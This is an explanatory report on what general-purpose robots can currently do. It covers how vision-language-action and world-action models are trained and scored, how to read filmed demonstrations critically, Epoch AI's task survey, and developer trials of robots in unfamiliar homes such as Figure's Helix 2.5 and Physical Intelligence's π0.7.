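# What general-purpose robots can do now and in the next few years

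## What a general-purpose robot is and how one is controlled and scored

A general-purpose robot is a machine meant to do many kinds of physical work in varied places, and to interact with the people there, without being programmed or trained again for each job. This definition describes what the developer intends, and judging how far any existing machine achieves it requires evidence. The learned control programs behind current attempts are recent. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the main line of development from a model called RT-2 in 2023 to systems that tidy homes that were not in their training data.

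A scripted industrial arm repeats a sequence of positions that an engineer has specified for one job, while fixtures and conveyors bring every part to the same spot. If a cup arrives a hand's width to the left, the gripper misses it unless someone has added a sensor and a rule for that case. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a paper on one of the company's own robot models, explains that most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses because people there have settled the objects and their locations in advance, so the robots need little ability to generalise. A general-purpose robot, by contrast, has to find the cup. It is controlled by a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings and an instruction into movements. Much of its work is manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by grasping, pushing, inserting, folding or using tools.

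A robot's shape doesn't determine whether it is general-purpose. A humanoid can be general-purpose, but it can also be as scripted as a welding arm. Figure, which builds humanoids, writes in *Introducing Helix 02* that most robots seen jumping or dancing replay motions planned offline, and that their behaviour collapses if an object shifts. Conversely, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, ran a general policy from Physical Intelligence on a pair of UR5e arms, an ordinary industrial model. The body does determine which jobs are physically possible. A particular body, with its arms, hands or grippers, sensors and reach, is called an embodiment. All the arms in Ai and colleagues' trials had simple two-jaw grippers, whereas Figure's humanoid has five-fingered hands whose fingertip sensors, by the company's account, register a force of three grams.

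### From an instruction to a movement

When a person tells a robot to put the cup in the sink, the instruction passes, on many robots, through three programs that run at different speeds: a planner, a policy and a controller. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common approach for humanoids and uses labels that have become popular among developers: System 2 for the planner, System 1 for the policy and System 0 for the controller. The chip maker NVIDIA used "System 1" and "System 2" in 2025 for its GR00T N1 model, by analogy with human reflexes and deliberation.

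The planner is usually a vision-language model, which is pretrained on images and text. It takes in the camera images and the sentence, and outputs the next step, such as "pick up the cup". Once the cup is in the gripper, the output changes to "carry the cup to the sink". π0.5 produces these steps in words, which a person can read and correct, while Figure's planner passes on a list of numbers that a person can't readily interpret. The planner can be slow in both cases because the step changes only every few seconds. One system in Kadam and Parsa's survey runs its planner about once a second. Developers use the term embodied-reasoning model for a vision-language model that plans, tracks progress and uses a policy or ready-made skills to move the robot.

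The policy takes as input the step, the latest images and the robot's current joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a short run of future movements. In π0.5, a chunk holds 50 successive sets of joint commands and lasts one second. π0.7 also outputs 50, but the robot carries out only 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk based on newer images. Most of Ai and colleagues' robots run at 50 commands a second, so they switch every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If someone slides the cup aside, the arm may keep heading for the old spot for about that long.

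Predicting movements in chunks lets a large model that produces only a few outputs a second supply the tens of commands a second that smooth motion needs. Kadam and Parsa add that it reduces the build-up of small errors. The crudest way to use chunks is to stop the robot while the model computes the next one, which causes visible pauses. Newer methods compute the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. They leave unchanged the movements that the robot will finish before the new chunk is ready, and fill in the rest so that the two chunks join.

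The controller turns the policy's targets into motor effort. For an arm on a table, the controller can be very simple. Ai and colleagues use a proportional-derivative controller, which drives a joint harder the further it is from its target and damps the motion to prevent overshoot. A humanoid needs a more complex controller, because lifting the cup shifts its balance and stepping forward changes what it can reach. The controller has to keep the robot upright while its legs, waist and arms move together. In Helix 02, the policy sends joint targets 200 times a second, and a small separate network adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure trained that network in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human motion.

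Some robots divide the work differently. π0.5 uses a single model to write the step and output the chunk. Huh and colleagues leave out the learned policy and let a general-purpose language model call fixed skills such as picking, placing and opening drawers. The division still helps diagnose failures. A robot that carries the cup to the bin has a planning fault, one that knocks the cup over probably has a fault in its policy, and one that topples on the way has a fault in its controller.

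### How developers train a policy

The most common kind of policy is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a model pretrained on images and text and extended to output robot movements. π0.7 is an example. A VLA learns these movements mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. Each recording is a training demonstration. Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, used about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, according to Kadam and Parsa.

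Training then adjusts the model to fit the recordings. Ai and colleagues give the objective in a form that, with the notation slightly simplified, reads:

maximise over θ: E_D [ log π_θ ( a(t … t+H) | o(t−T … t), C(t) ) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, and E_D for an average over the collection of recordings, D. The letter a stands for the recorded movements from moment t over the following H steps, o for the images and joint positions up to that moment, and C for the prompt, such as "pick up the cup". Training adjusts θ to make the operators' recorded movements as probable as possible, given the images, joint positions and prompt.

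The training formula doesn't measure whether the cup reached the sink. A model that does well on it reproduces whatever is in the recordings, including fumbles, so developers have usually thrown poor recordings away. Ai and colleagues instead keep many of them and label them. The prompt attached to a recording gives its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

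Operators also differ from one another. If half of them take a cup by the handle and half by the rim, the average of the two grasps may miss the cup. Many VLAs therefore generate movements by diffusion or flow matching, methods that start from random numbers and refine them, in five passes in the case of π0.7, into one coherent movement. (Strictly, flow matching maximises an approximate lower bound on the likelihood in the formula, as Ai and colleagues point out.)

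After imitation training, developers often fine-tune the policy, which means training it further on data from one task, place or robot. Some also use reinforcement learning, which, unlike imitation, takes outcomes into account. In RECAP, a method described by Kadam and Parsa, a second model estimates how much better than expected each action turned out. The policy learns from that estimate along with demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by experts.

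A world-action model is a policy that predicts upcoming video frames and the robot's movements together. It usually starts from a model pretrained to generate video, and NVIDIA's GR00T 2 is an example. *LaLa-World* (2026) contrasts a VLA, which predicts only actions, with a person about to move a cup, who can also picture how it will travel and where it will end up. In Kadam and Parsa's notation, a VLA learns π(A | o), the probability of the actions A given the present observation o. A world-action model learns p(O, A | o, ℓ), the joint probability of the future frames O and the actions A, given the observation and the instruction ℓ.

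With the extra term, a recording of a robot lifting a cup teaches the model to predict both how the gripper closes and how the cup rises. A video of a person doing the dishes, which contains no robot commands, can still train it to predict frames. Kadam and Parsa note that such models tend to be weaker at language and reasoning, and that generating video takes a lot of computation. DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, reached about seven control updates a second only after its developers had made it 38 times faster.

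Systems differ in how closely the predicted video and the movements depend on each other. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) distinguish four arrangements in *From World Models to World Action Models*. In the first, the system generates a video of the task and another model works out the movements that connect the frames, so a flawed video leads to flawed movements. In the second, the system passes on the video model's internal features instead of a finished video, which takes less computation but is harder to inspect. In the third, it generates frames and movements jointly. In the fourth, it predicts frames only during training, as an additional exercise. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) places a model named Fast-WAM in this last group. After training, Fast-WAM outputs only movements, as a VLA does. The line between world action models and VLAs is also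 less clear for π0.7, a VLA whose prompt can include a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

### What counts as new

Developers often report that a robot did something zero-shot, meaning without training on the thing said to be new. The claim has little content until one knows what was new. Five kinds of novelty are worth keeping apart:

| What is new | With the cup | What training may have covered |
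|---|---|---|
| Place | A kitchen absent from the training data | Cups, sinks and this task in other kitchens |
| Object | A lidded travel mug, after training on open cups | The kitchen and the task |
| Instruction | "Put what I drank from with the dirty dishes" | The cup, the sink and the movements |
| Embodiment | A longer and heavier arm | The task, as performed by other robots |
| Task | Rinsing the cup and hanging it on a hook | Cups, taps and hooks in other jobs |

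Success with one kind of generalization is weak evidence about the others. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 to handle new homes, and wrote that new skills and high dexterity were not the goal. Even a small change of scene can make a policy fail. Kadam and Parsa report a simulated test in which two well-known VLAs both scored above 90% on the standard version but 0% after the testers moved objects slightly from their training positions.

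Claims about transfer between robot bodies need particular care. When Ai and colleagues tested laundry folding on the UR5e arms, their training data already included those arms doing other jobs and other robots folding laundry. Only the combination was new, so this was a real test of transfer, but an easier one than testing on a body absent from the training data.

New tasks are the hardest kind of novelty to establish. Ai and colleagues concede that their collection of recordings is so large and varied that they cannot be certain which tasks are unseen. A related skill may appear in the data under another label or incidentally during another task. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, and that a user who wants the job done need not care whether the task is completely new. The distinction does matter for forecasting what robots will do in unfamiliar work,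 because a robot can recombine only the skills it already has.

### How researchers score a trial

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task, so it depends on what the testers count as complete. In the espresso task, Ai and colleagues required the robot to dispense and tamp the grounds, lock the holder into the correct part of the machine, run the extraction, and set the cup on its saucer, in that order.

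Task progress gives partial credit instead. The same researchers score changing a bin bag out of 12 points, with separate points for steps such as opening the cabinet, lifting out the old bag and stretching the new one over the rim. Task progress and success rate can differ widely. If a robot earns one point each for grasping a cup, carrying it and placing it in the sink, but drops it at the sink every time, its task progress is 67% and its success rate is zero. Sources do not always use the two terms this way. Physical Intelligence's success rate for π0.5 is an average over subtasks, such as the percentage of objects that ended up where they belonged, so it is closer to task progress as defined here.

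Throughput is the number of successful completions per minute or hour. A robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time completes 19 tasks an hour, while one that takes two minutes and succeeds 80% of the time completes 24. Which is better depends on how serious a failure is, and a broken glass is worse than a badly folded towel. Developers sometimes report throughput only relative to another model, as Ai and colleagues do when they compare π0.7 with more specialised policies. A relative figure does not show how fast either robot is.

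An intervention occurs whenever a person must help, reset or take over the robot. Counting interventions shows how much the other scores depend on human labour, since a robot can finish every job and still need someone beside it all day. Help can also be verbal. In some of Ai and colleagues' trials, a person talked the robot through an unfamiliar job one step at a time, doing the planning that the robot would otherwise have to do itself.

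### Small samples and long jobs

Robot trials take time, and testers often run only ten or twenty per task. Take a robot that puts the cup in the sink nine times out of ten. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval for its true success rate:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 0.9, n = 10 trials and z = 1.96, the interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Ninety successes in a hundred trials would narrow the interval to between 83% and 94%. Even with ten successes in ten trials, the interval extends down to about 72%.

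Comparisons between robots are even less reliable with so few trials. Suppose one policy succeeds in nine of ten trials and another in six of ten. If the two were equally good and had 15 successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 30% of the time. The interval also accounts only for chance. Testing with one cup in one kitchen gives little evidence about performance in other kitchens, even if the testers run many more trials in the same one.

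Long jobs are also difficult because they give a robot more chances to fail. If a job has 20 steps and failing any of them ruins it, a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish the job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.7% of the time. Real jobs can be longer. Figure counts 61 actions in its dishwasher demonstration, and a robot that succeeded at each action 95% of the time and couldn't recover from a failure would complete them all about 4% of the time.

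Retries make the whole job much more likely to succeed. Suppose the system detects every failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the whole job succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, about 95%. Retrying adds an average of only one attempt per job.

The assumptions are generous, though. If the system detects only half of the failures, the figure falls from 95% to about 59%. Failures also tend to repeat, since a grasp that slipped on a wet cup is likely to slip again. Some can't be retried at all, such as when the cup breaks. So on a long job, detecting and undoing mistakes can matter as much as skill at the individual steps.

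NVIDIA's own tests of GR00T 2 on toy assembly are consistent with this. According to a Russian-language news report, *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), the robots built each of three toys in 97% or 98% of attempts when a reasoning model tracked progress and chose the next step, and in 71% to 84% without it. Retries may not explain the whole gain, because the reasoning model also divided the job into stages. The reasoning model slowed the work, too. In a waste-sorting test, the robot waited an average of more than seven seconds between decisions, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026).

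## Filmed demonstrations and what they leave out

Much of the public evidence about general-purpose robots is video. An honest video of a robot loading a dishwasher proves that its hands can hold a plate and that its control policy completed the task at least once. A viewer can't tell from the video how often the robot fails, how fast it moves if the footage is sped up, how many training demonstrations came from that same kitchen, or whether a person was controlling it remotely.

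People tend to fill these gaps by judging the robot as they would a person. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a single performance like this leads viewers to wrongly assume the robot has a human's general competence. Jonathan Hurst, who cofounded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, makes the same point about dancing robots in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), and adds that many start-ups exploit the mistake to raise money. Sergey Levine, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any room is much harder than one staged backflip. Hurst and Levine both have companies to promote, and Physical Intelligence publishes its own films.

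### Four minutes in a kitchen

In January 2026 Figure released a film of its humanoid, running the Helix 02 model, emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes away across a full-sized kitchen, reloading the machine and starting it. Figure says nobody reset the scene, intervened or teleoperated the robot during the four-minute run. It counts 61 actions in the correct order, including some recovery from errors. When its hands are full, the robot shuts a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure believes no humanoid had previously completed a longer or more complex task autonomously.

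Figure gives neither a success rate nor the number of attempts, so the film could have been made with a robot that fails more than nine times in ten. A robot with the 4% chance of completing a full run calculated earlier (95% success per action, no recovery) would have an 89% chance of at least one perfect take in 50 attempts. Those attempts would take three hours and twenty minutes, plus the time to put the dishes back.

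The long take does rule out some poor robots, though. A robot that succeeded at 90% of its actions would complete a perfect run about once in 620 attempts, or once in 41 hours of filming. At 80%, it would do so once in more than 800,000 attempts. These figures assume that failures at different steps are independent, but they show why a long continuous take is better evidence than a ten-second clip. If recoveries count as successes, the individual steps must have been fairly dependable in that kitchen.

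Helix 02 depended on data that Figure had collected in the same places where the robot later worked, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found no demonstration of transfer to a new kitchen. They estimate that the robot was about 40% slower than a person, and note that it handled glasses, bowls and plates but no forks or knives. They also list variations that nobody had tested on kitchen robots, such as dried food on the plates or a nearly full dishwasher.

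Figure published four shorter films alongside the dishwasher sequence. In one, the robot pushes a syringe plunger to dispense what the company calls "exactly 5 ml". Figure doesn't provide the series of measured volumes needed to judge that claim.

### An hour of packages

When a film shows a robot repeating a task, viewers can count the attempts. In 2025 Figure released an uncut hour of its earlier humanoid, Figure 02, working at a conveyor. The robot picked up boxes, padded envelopes and plastic bags, and turned each one so that its barcode faced down towards a scanner. Xataka On's *After Working Alone for an Hour, the Figure 02 Robot Can Retain* reports that the robot needed no direct intervention.

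Figure claimed an accuracy of about 95%, which in its *Scaling Helix* is the share of packages whose label ended up correctly oriented. In the company's controlled evaluations, the share was 94.4%, and the robot took an average of 4.31 seconds per package. A larger network cut the time to 4.05 seconds and kept the share above 92%. At 4.31 seconds per package, the robot handles about 835 packages an hour and leaves about 47 labels facing the wrong way. A warehouse without a second scanner would need someone to deal with a wrongly oriented package about every 75 seconds.

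Figure describes the robot as close to human speed, but Rivière and Denain judge that it was roughly four times slower than an average worker over the hour. If the robot took about four seconds per package, their worker would be handling one package every second, which seems very fast for this job. The filmed robot may have been slower than the average in Figure's evaluations, or the survey may overstate the gap. Neither source gives a timed comparison with a person doing the same work.

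The hour of footage also doesn't show how much training went into this one job. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, which describes an earlier version, reports that eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations could produce a dexterous policy. For the later version, Figure's researchers compared policies trained on about 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours. From 10 to 60 hours, the time per package fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds and the share of correct labels rose from 88.2% to 94.4%. Collecting sixty hours of demonstrations is a small task for a warehouse with a steady flow of similar packages, but doing so for each of a household's hundreds of different chores would be impractical.

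In a second film, a person holds out a hand, and the robot gives them the package instead of putting it on the conveyor. The robot's training data included several demonstrations of people waiting for a package in this way. A viewer who doesn't know that could easily think the robot understands social gestures in general.

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its newer humanoids sorting packages for more than 24 hours. According to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same packages. He considered the broadcast a test of reliability rather than a realistic benchmark of throughput. As with repeated trials in a single kitchen, extra hours with the same packages show little about how the robot would handle others.

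The livestream also let outsiders see mistakes that an edited film would omit. In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, a post to a robotics mailing list, Alan noted many boxes with the label facing sideways and a soft package that fell off the conveyor. He also saw Figure swap the working robot about once an hour, and concluded that continuous operation took three robots. Online viewers suspected a hidden operator. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, replied that the robots were fully autonomous, but viewers had no other evidence of this.

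### The Robot Olympics

Figure chose the tasks in its own films. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set tasks for robot makers to attempt, publishing 15 household challenges in five categories, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he expected robots to need a year or a year and a half to complete the hardest. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

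Physical Intelligence's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), claims that the company's robot completed the gold task in three of five categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two, it claims silver for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. The robot's body ruled out the gold tasks in those two categories. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so it couldn't turn the shirt the right way out before hanging it. It couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, and Physical Intelligence didn't count its attempt with one because the tool broke the rules.

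The films show the robot succeeding, but in the results published with them, its success rate averaged 52% across the tasks and its task progress averaged 72%. Physical Intelligence says it hadn't done everything possible to raise reliability, and that most of the work was collecting data, which took under nine hours for most tasks.

For comparison, the company also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that lacked the robot pretraining behind its own π0.6 model. The standard model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% task progress. This comparison is the strongest part of the evidence, and a film couldn't have shown it, because a viewer can't tell whether a policy learned a task from nine hours of data or nine hundred. The result suggests that training on many earlier robot tasks makes a new one much easier to learn, at least for this company's robots.

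A skill that a robot learns easily may not be robust. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times more data. The results nevertheless shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He still expects a long gap between a laboratory video and a product, and cites Waymo, which was driving on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

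### Epoch AI's survey

Rivière and Denain made a systematic attempt to grade this kind of material. Their survey, dated 10 February 2026, covers 14 tasks in industry, housework and navigation. For each task they took whichever robot performed best, whatever its shape, and excluded scripted and teleoperated machines. They considered reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and operating constraints, and transfer to new places and objects. They then assigned one of five grades:

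- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the work in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- Production deployment: robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality.

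| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial work** | | |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots had plugged in cables only where the ports were easy to reach |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | The best robot positioned one type of plank while a person did the screwing |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Robots were typically 3 to 5 times slower than people, with no transfer to new objects |
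| Sort packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Figure's uncut hour, but no known deployment |
| Pick and place varied items | Production deployment | Robots did this in working warehouses |
| **Housework** | | |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had learned new recipes from a few demonstrations |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and wet the leaves |
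| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot combined dishes, storage and wiping |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Robots had folded unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot had tidied unfamiliar homes, though often not at the first try |
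| **Navigation** | | |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot deployment | Autonomous wheelchairs carried airport passengers between floors |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Robots served paying customers in small zones |
| Maneuver underwater | Production deployment | Several organisations used autonomous vehicles for inspection |

Robots were doing all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects. That one was warehouse picking, done by machines such as Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch.

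Rivière and Denain explain the gap between navigation and manipulation by how much error each tolerates. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off its path and still arrive, but a gripper that is 10 centimetres off misses the glass. Manipulation also requires the robot to press hard enough to hold the glass without breaking it, whereas a travelling robot mostly avoids touching things. Simulated practice also carries over to the real world more reliably for navigation, so developers depend less on slow and expensive physical trials. Even so, wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road, and the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery.

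The survey treats transfer as the main obstacle to wider use, ahead of speed. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they could work about 20 hours a day. Twenty hours of robot work equals nearly seven hours of a person's work at a third of human speed, but only two at a tenth, so longer hours make up for slowness only in the faster robots. Speed matters less in a home because the owner can be elsewhere. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. They list Figure's humanoid at $130,000.

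The grades depend heavily on how the survey defines each task. Cooking includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, while none of the navigation tasks include a similar requirement. The underwater task excludes manipulation. The grading also isn't fully consistent. Kitchen cleaning got a low grade partly because no single robot did every part of the job. The same was true of transporting a person through a building, yet that task counts as a pilot deployment because several robots together covered most of the requirements in real buildings. For some tasks, Rivière and Denain had little to go on except the developers' films and claims, so even careful sorting couldn't recover the failures that a company had left out.

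Later results suggest that the survey's February grades for bedrooms and packages may now be too low. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids resetting a bedroom together in two minutes, much faster than the robots in the films the survey graded, which developers often sped up by as much as tenfold. More importantly, in September 2026 Figure's next model, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of trials in homes and with objects absent from its training data, according to company figures reported by Infobae. For order packing, Physical Intelligence has published success rates and throughput from customer deployments, where a remote team still intervenes. None of these results concerns furniture assembly or cooking.

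### Questions for a robot video

Dipam Patel, a doctoral student at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that viewers should assume a person may be controlling the robot unless the developer explicitly says it is autonomous. He also recommends checking the playback speed and whether the robot is new to the setting. Other useful questions are who chose the task, what counted as success, how many attempts the developer made, and how much of the training used the objects in the film.

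Physical Intelligence's film of a robot opening a lock with a key does well on some of these questions. Holson, an outsider, chose the task. The company attributes the performance to a fine-tuned policy, so the claim of autonomy is explicit. Success is easy to define because the lock either opens or stays shut. The company made one change to the task by having the robot pick up the key from a table instead of taking it from a person. The robot still had to turn the key around in its grippers without putting it down.

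The robot's speed and success rate are less impressive. Rivière and Denain estimate that it took about five times as long as a person. The 52% success rate is an average over all the tasks, so the rate for the key could be well above or below it.

To judge a filmed demonstration, it helps most to know whether the robot trained on the objects shown. Physical Intelligence filmed the robot opening a lockbox and a door. The film shows that a simple gripper without force sensing can use a key, which Holson had thought would require a sense of touch. But Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. They found no demonstration with other locks. To find out whether the robot could open an unfamiliar front door, testers would have to try it on locks it hadn't trained on, set at different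 heights and angles, and report every attempt.

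## Developers' trials of unfamiliar homes, objects and tasks

Developers have tested robots in unfamiliar homes, with toys and towels the robots had never handled, and on jobs nobody had demonstrated to them. In each case the developer chose the tasks, ran the trials and scored them. No outside group is known to have repeated any of these trials, so the results are the companies' own figures, even where a company set careful rules in advance.

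### Trained chores in new homes

An early example is π0.5, a model that Physical Intelligence published in April 2025. The company had mobile robots put away dishes, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor in homes absent from the training data, though the robots had trained on these chores in other homes. They completed 83% of the subtasks on average. In a simpler test, the robot had to move a named object of an unfamiliar kind into a drawer, and it completed 94%.

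Physical Intelligence then retrained the model with parts of the data left out. Without images and text from the web, the cleaning score barely changed (82%), but the score with unfamiliar objects fell to 74%. Web data can teach a robot what an object looks like and what people call it, even if the robot has never handled one. Removing recordings from stationary robots in many other homes lowered the scores much more, to 57% for cleaning and 31% for unfamiliar objects.

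In another experiment, the company varied the number of environments in the training data and compared π0.5 with a control model trained on data from the test homes. With about 100 training environments, π0.5 did nearly as well as the control, so most of its remaining failures probably came from the difficulty of the chores rather than the unfamiliarity of the homes.

In September 2026 Figure ran a test with stricter scoring. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and gave its humanoid, running Helix 2.5, three chores: collecting toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Figure had already fine-tuned the model on all three chores with data from other places, as 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, points out. Adcock's (2026) announcement that the robots were working "without any new training" is therefore true of the homes and objects, but not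 of the chores.

Infobae describes the rules. Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the fine-tuning data. The robot used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces each home had. Figure fixed one version of the model for each chore and didn't adjust it between homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, and any intervention for safety made it a failure. The requirements were:

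- Living room: put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most one minute per toy.
- Towels: fold each towel so that its four corners nearly meet, within an inch, in at most three minutes.
- Bed: bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth, with one minute per pillow and one per side of the duvet.

Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If the trials were independent, the Wilson formula would give a 95% interval of 52% to 61%. The real uncertainty is wider because each home had an average of 14 trials, all with the same rooms and furniture.

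This 56% isn't necessarily worse than π0.5's 83%, which includes credit for partly finished jobs. A robot that collects 14 toys without losing any in 56% of trials has to succeed with each toy about 96% of the time, and 96% would be its score if each toy counted separately.

Figure also measured how much Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour, contributed to the result. It trained a second model with the same architecture, settings and chore data but without pretraining on Index. This model succeeded in 9% of trials in blind evaluations. (*Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 8.3%.) Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 9% and 56% over hundreds of trials.

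The comparison model was a weak baseline, though, because it started from random weights. Developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model, as Figure did with Helix 02. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining. To show that Index is better than the usual starting point, Figure would need to train an ordinary vision-language model on the same chore data and compare the results.

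Helix 2.5 had probably also learned a good deal about the chores from recordings of people. 爱范儿 reports that no single test chore made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used in pretraining. Леви reports that participants record everyday activities for Index with a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, one day adds about 50,000 hours, and 1.9% of that is more than 900 hours. The pretraining data could therefore have included many hours of people doing a test chore, such as making a bed, in other homes.

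The comparison with Helix 02 may matter more in practice. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much adaptation data, had the same success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had in a single place where Figure had collected data. If that holds up, a manufacturer could sell a robot without first sending people to collect data in the buyer's home.

Figure published about four hours of footage. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one sequence in which the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half, missed its last object and tried again from another angle. The robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

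If a household asked for each of the three chores once a day, the robot would fail more than once a day on average. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* calls the success rate too low for everyday chores and notes that Figure doesn't claim to have solved general humanoid robotics. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* says the results have had no independent peer review.

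### Prompts that describe how to do the job

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026 and tested it on more kinds of novelty than Figure did with Helix 2.5. Much of the development work went into the prompt. Earlier models in the series received a short task description, to which π0.7's prompt can add quality labels and generated pictures. The prompt can also specify whether the robot should control its joints or the position of its gripper.

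One prompt for peeling vegetables sets a target length of 8,000 time steps, or 160 seconds at 50 commands a second. Ai and colleagues set each task's target at the 15th percentile of the lengths of its recordings, so the robot is told to work faster than in about 85% of them.

The pictures, called subgoal images, supply details that words leave out. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify where to grip the handle. A separate model with 14 billion parameters uses the current camera views and the step to generate views of the scene with the step completed. These include the view from the camera on each wrist, so they can show the gripper in place on the handle. The model produces new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. Generating them takes 1.25 seconds on four NVIDIA H100 processors, while the robot keeps moving.

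Generated pictures can contain errors, so the researchers trained π0.7 on a mixture of real later frames and generated ones, which helps it tolerate somewhat inaccurate pictures. They included pictures in only a quarter of the examples, so π0.7 can also work without any.

To test the quality labels, Ai and colleagues ranked their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and neatness. They then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings, with and without labels. Adding the poorer recordings could make the robot worse without labels, but with them, performance kept improving as the collection grew, even though its average quality fell. The model can still learn how cloth moves from a bad fold that is labelled, and a user can then request a good fold in the prompt.

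Such recordings helped π0.7 do familiar jobs without separate fine-tuning. At doing laundry, making espresso and building boxes, it matched the success rates of earlier models that the company had tuned for each job with reinforcement learning. Its training data included recordings made by those models. The advantage of π0.7 is that one model covers all these jobs, whereas Figure used a different fixed version of Helix 2.5 for each chore.

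### Unfamiliar and reversed instructions

Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 follows instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They wrote 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in sequence, such as rearranging objects, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. The score was the percentage of instructions the robot followed, so a robot could score well without finishing every sequence. π0.7 scored much higher than π0.5 and its successor, π0.6.

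The rooms were new, but the instructions may already have appeared in the varied training data. The researchers therefore also wrote some deliberately odd instructions. For example, a person would ask for the object they would use to eat soup instead of saying "pick up the spoon", or would ask for the fruit on the largest plate. All the models handled plainly worded requests. π0.7 did significantly better than the others on the odd ones, and better still with subgoal images.

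The image-generating model probably helps because it learned from web images and videos as well as robot recordings. It can turn an indirect description, such as the object that goes with soup, into a picture of a gripper holding a spoon. The policy then has to match the picture instead of working out which object is meant.

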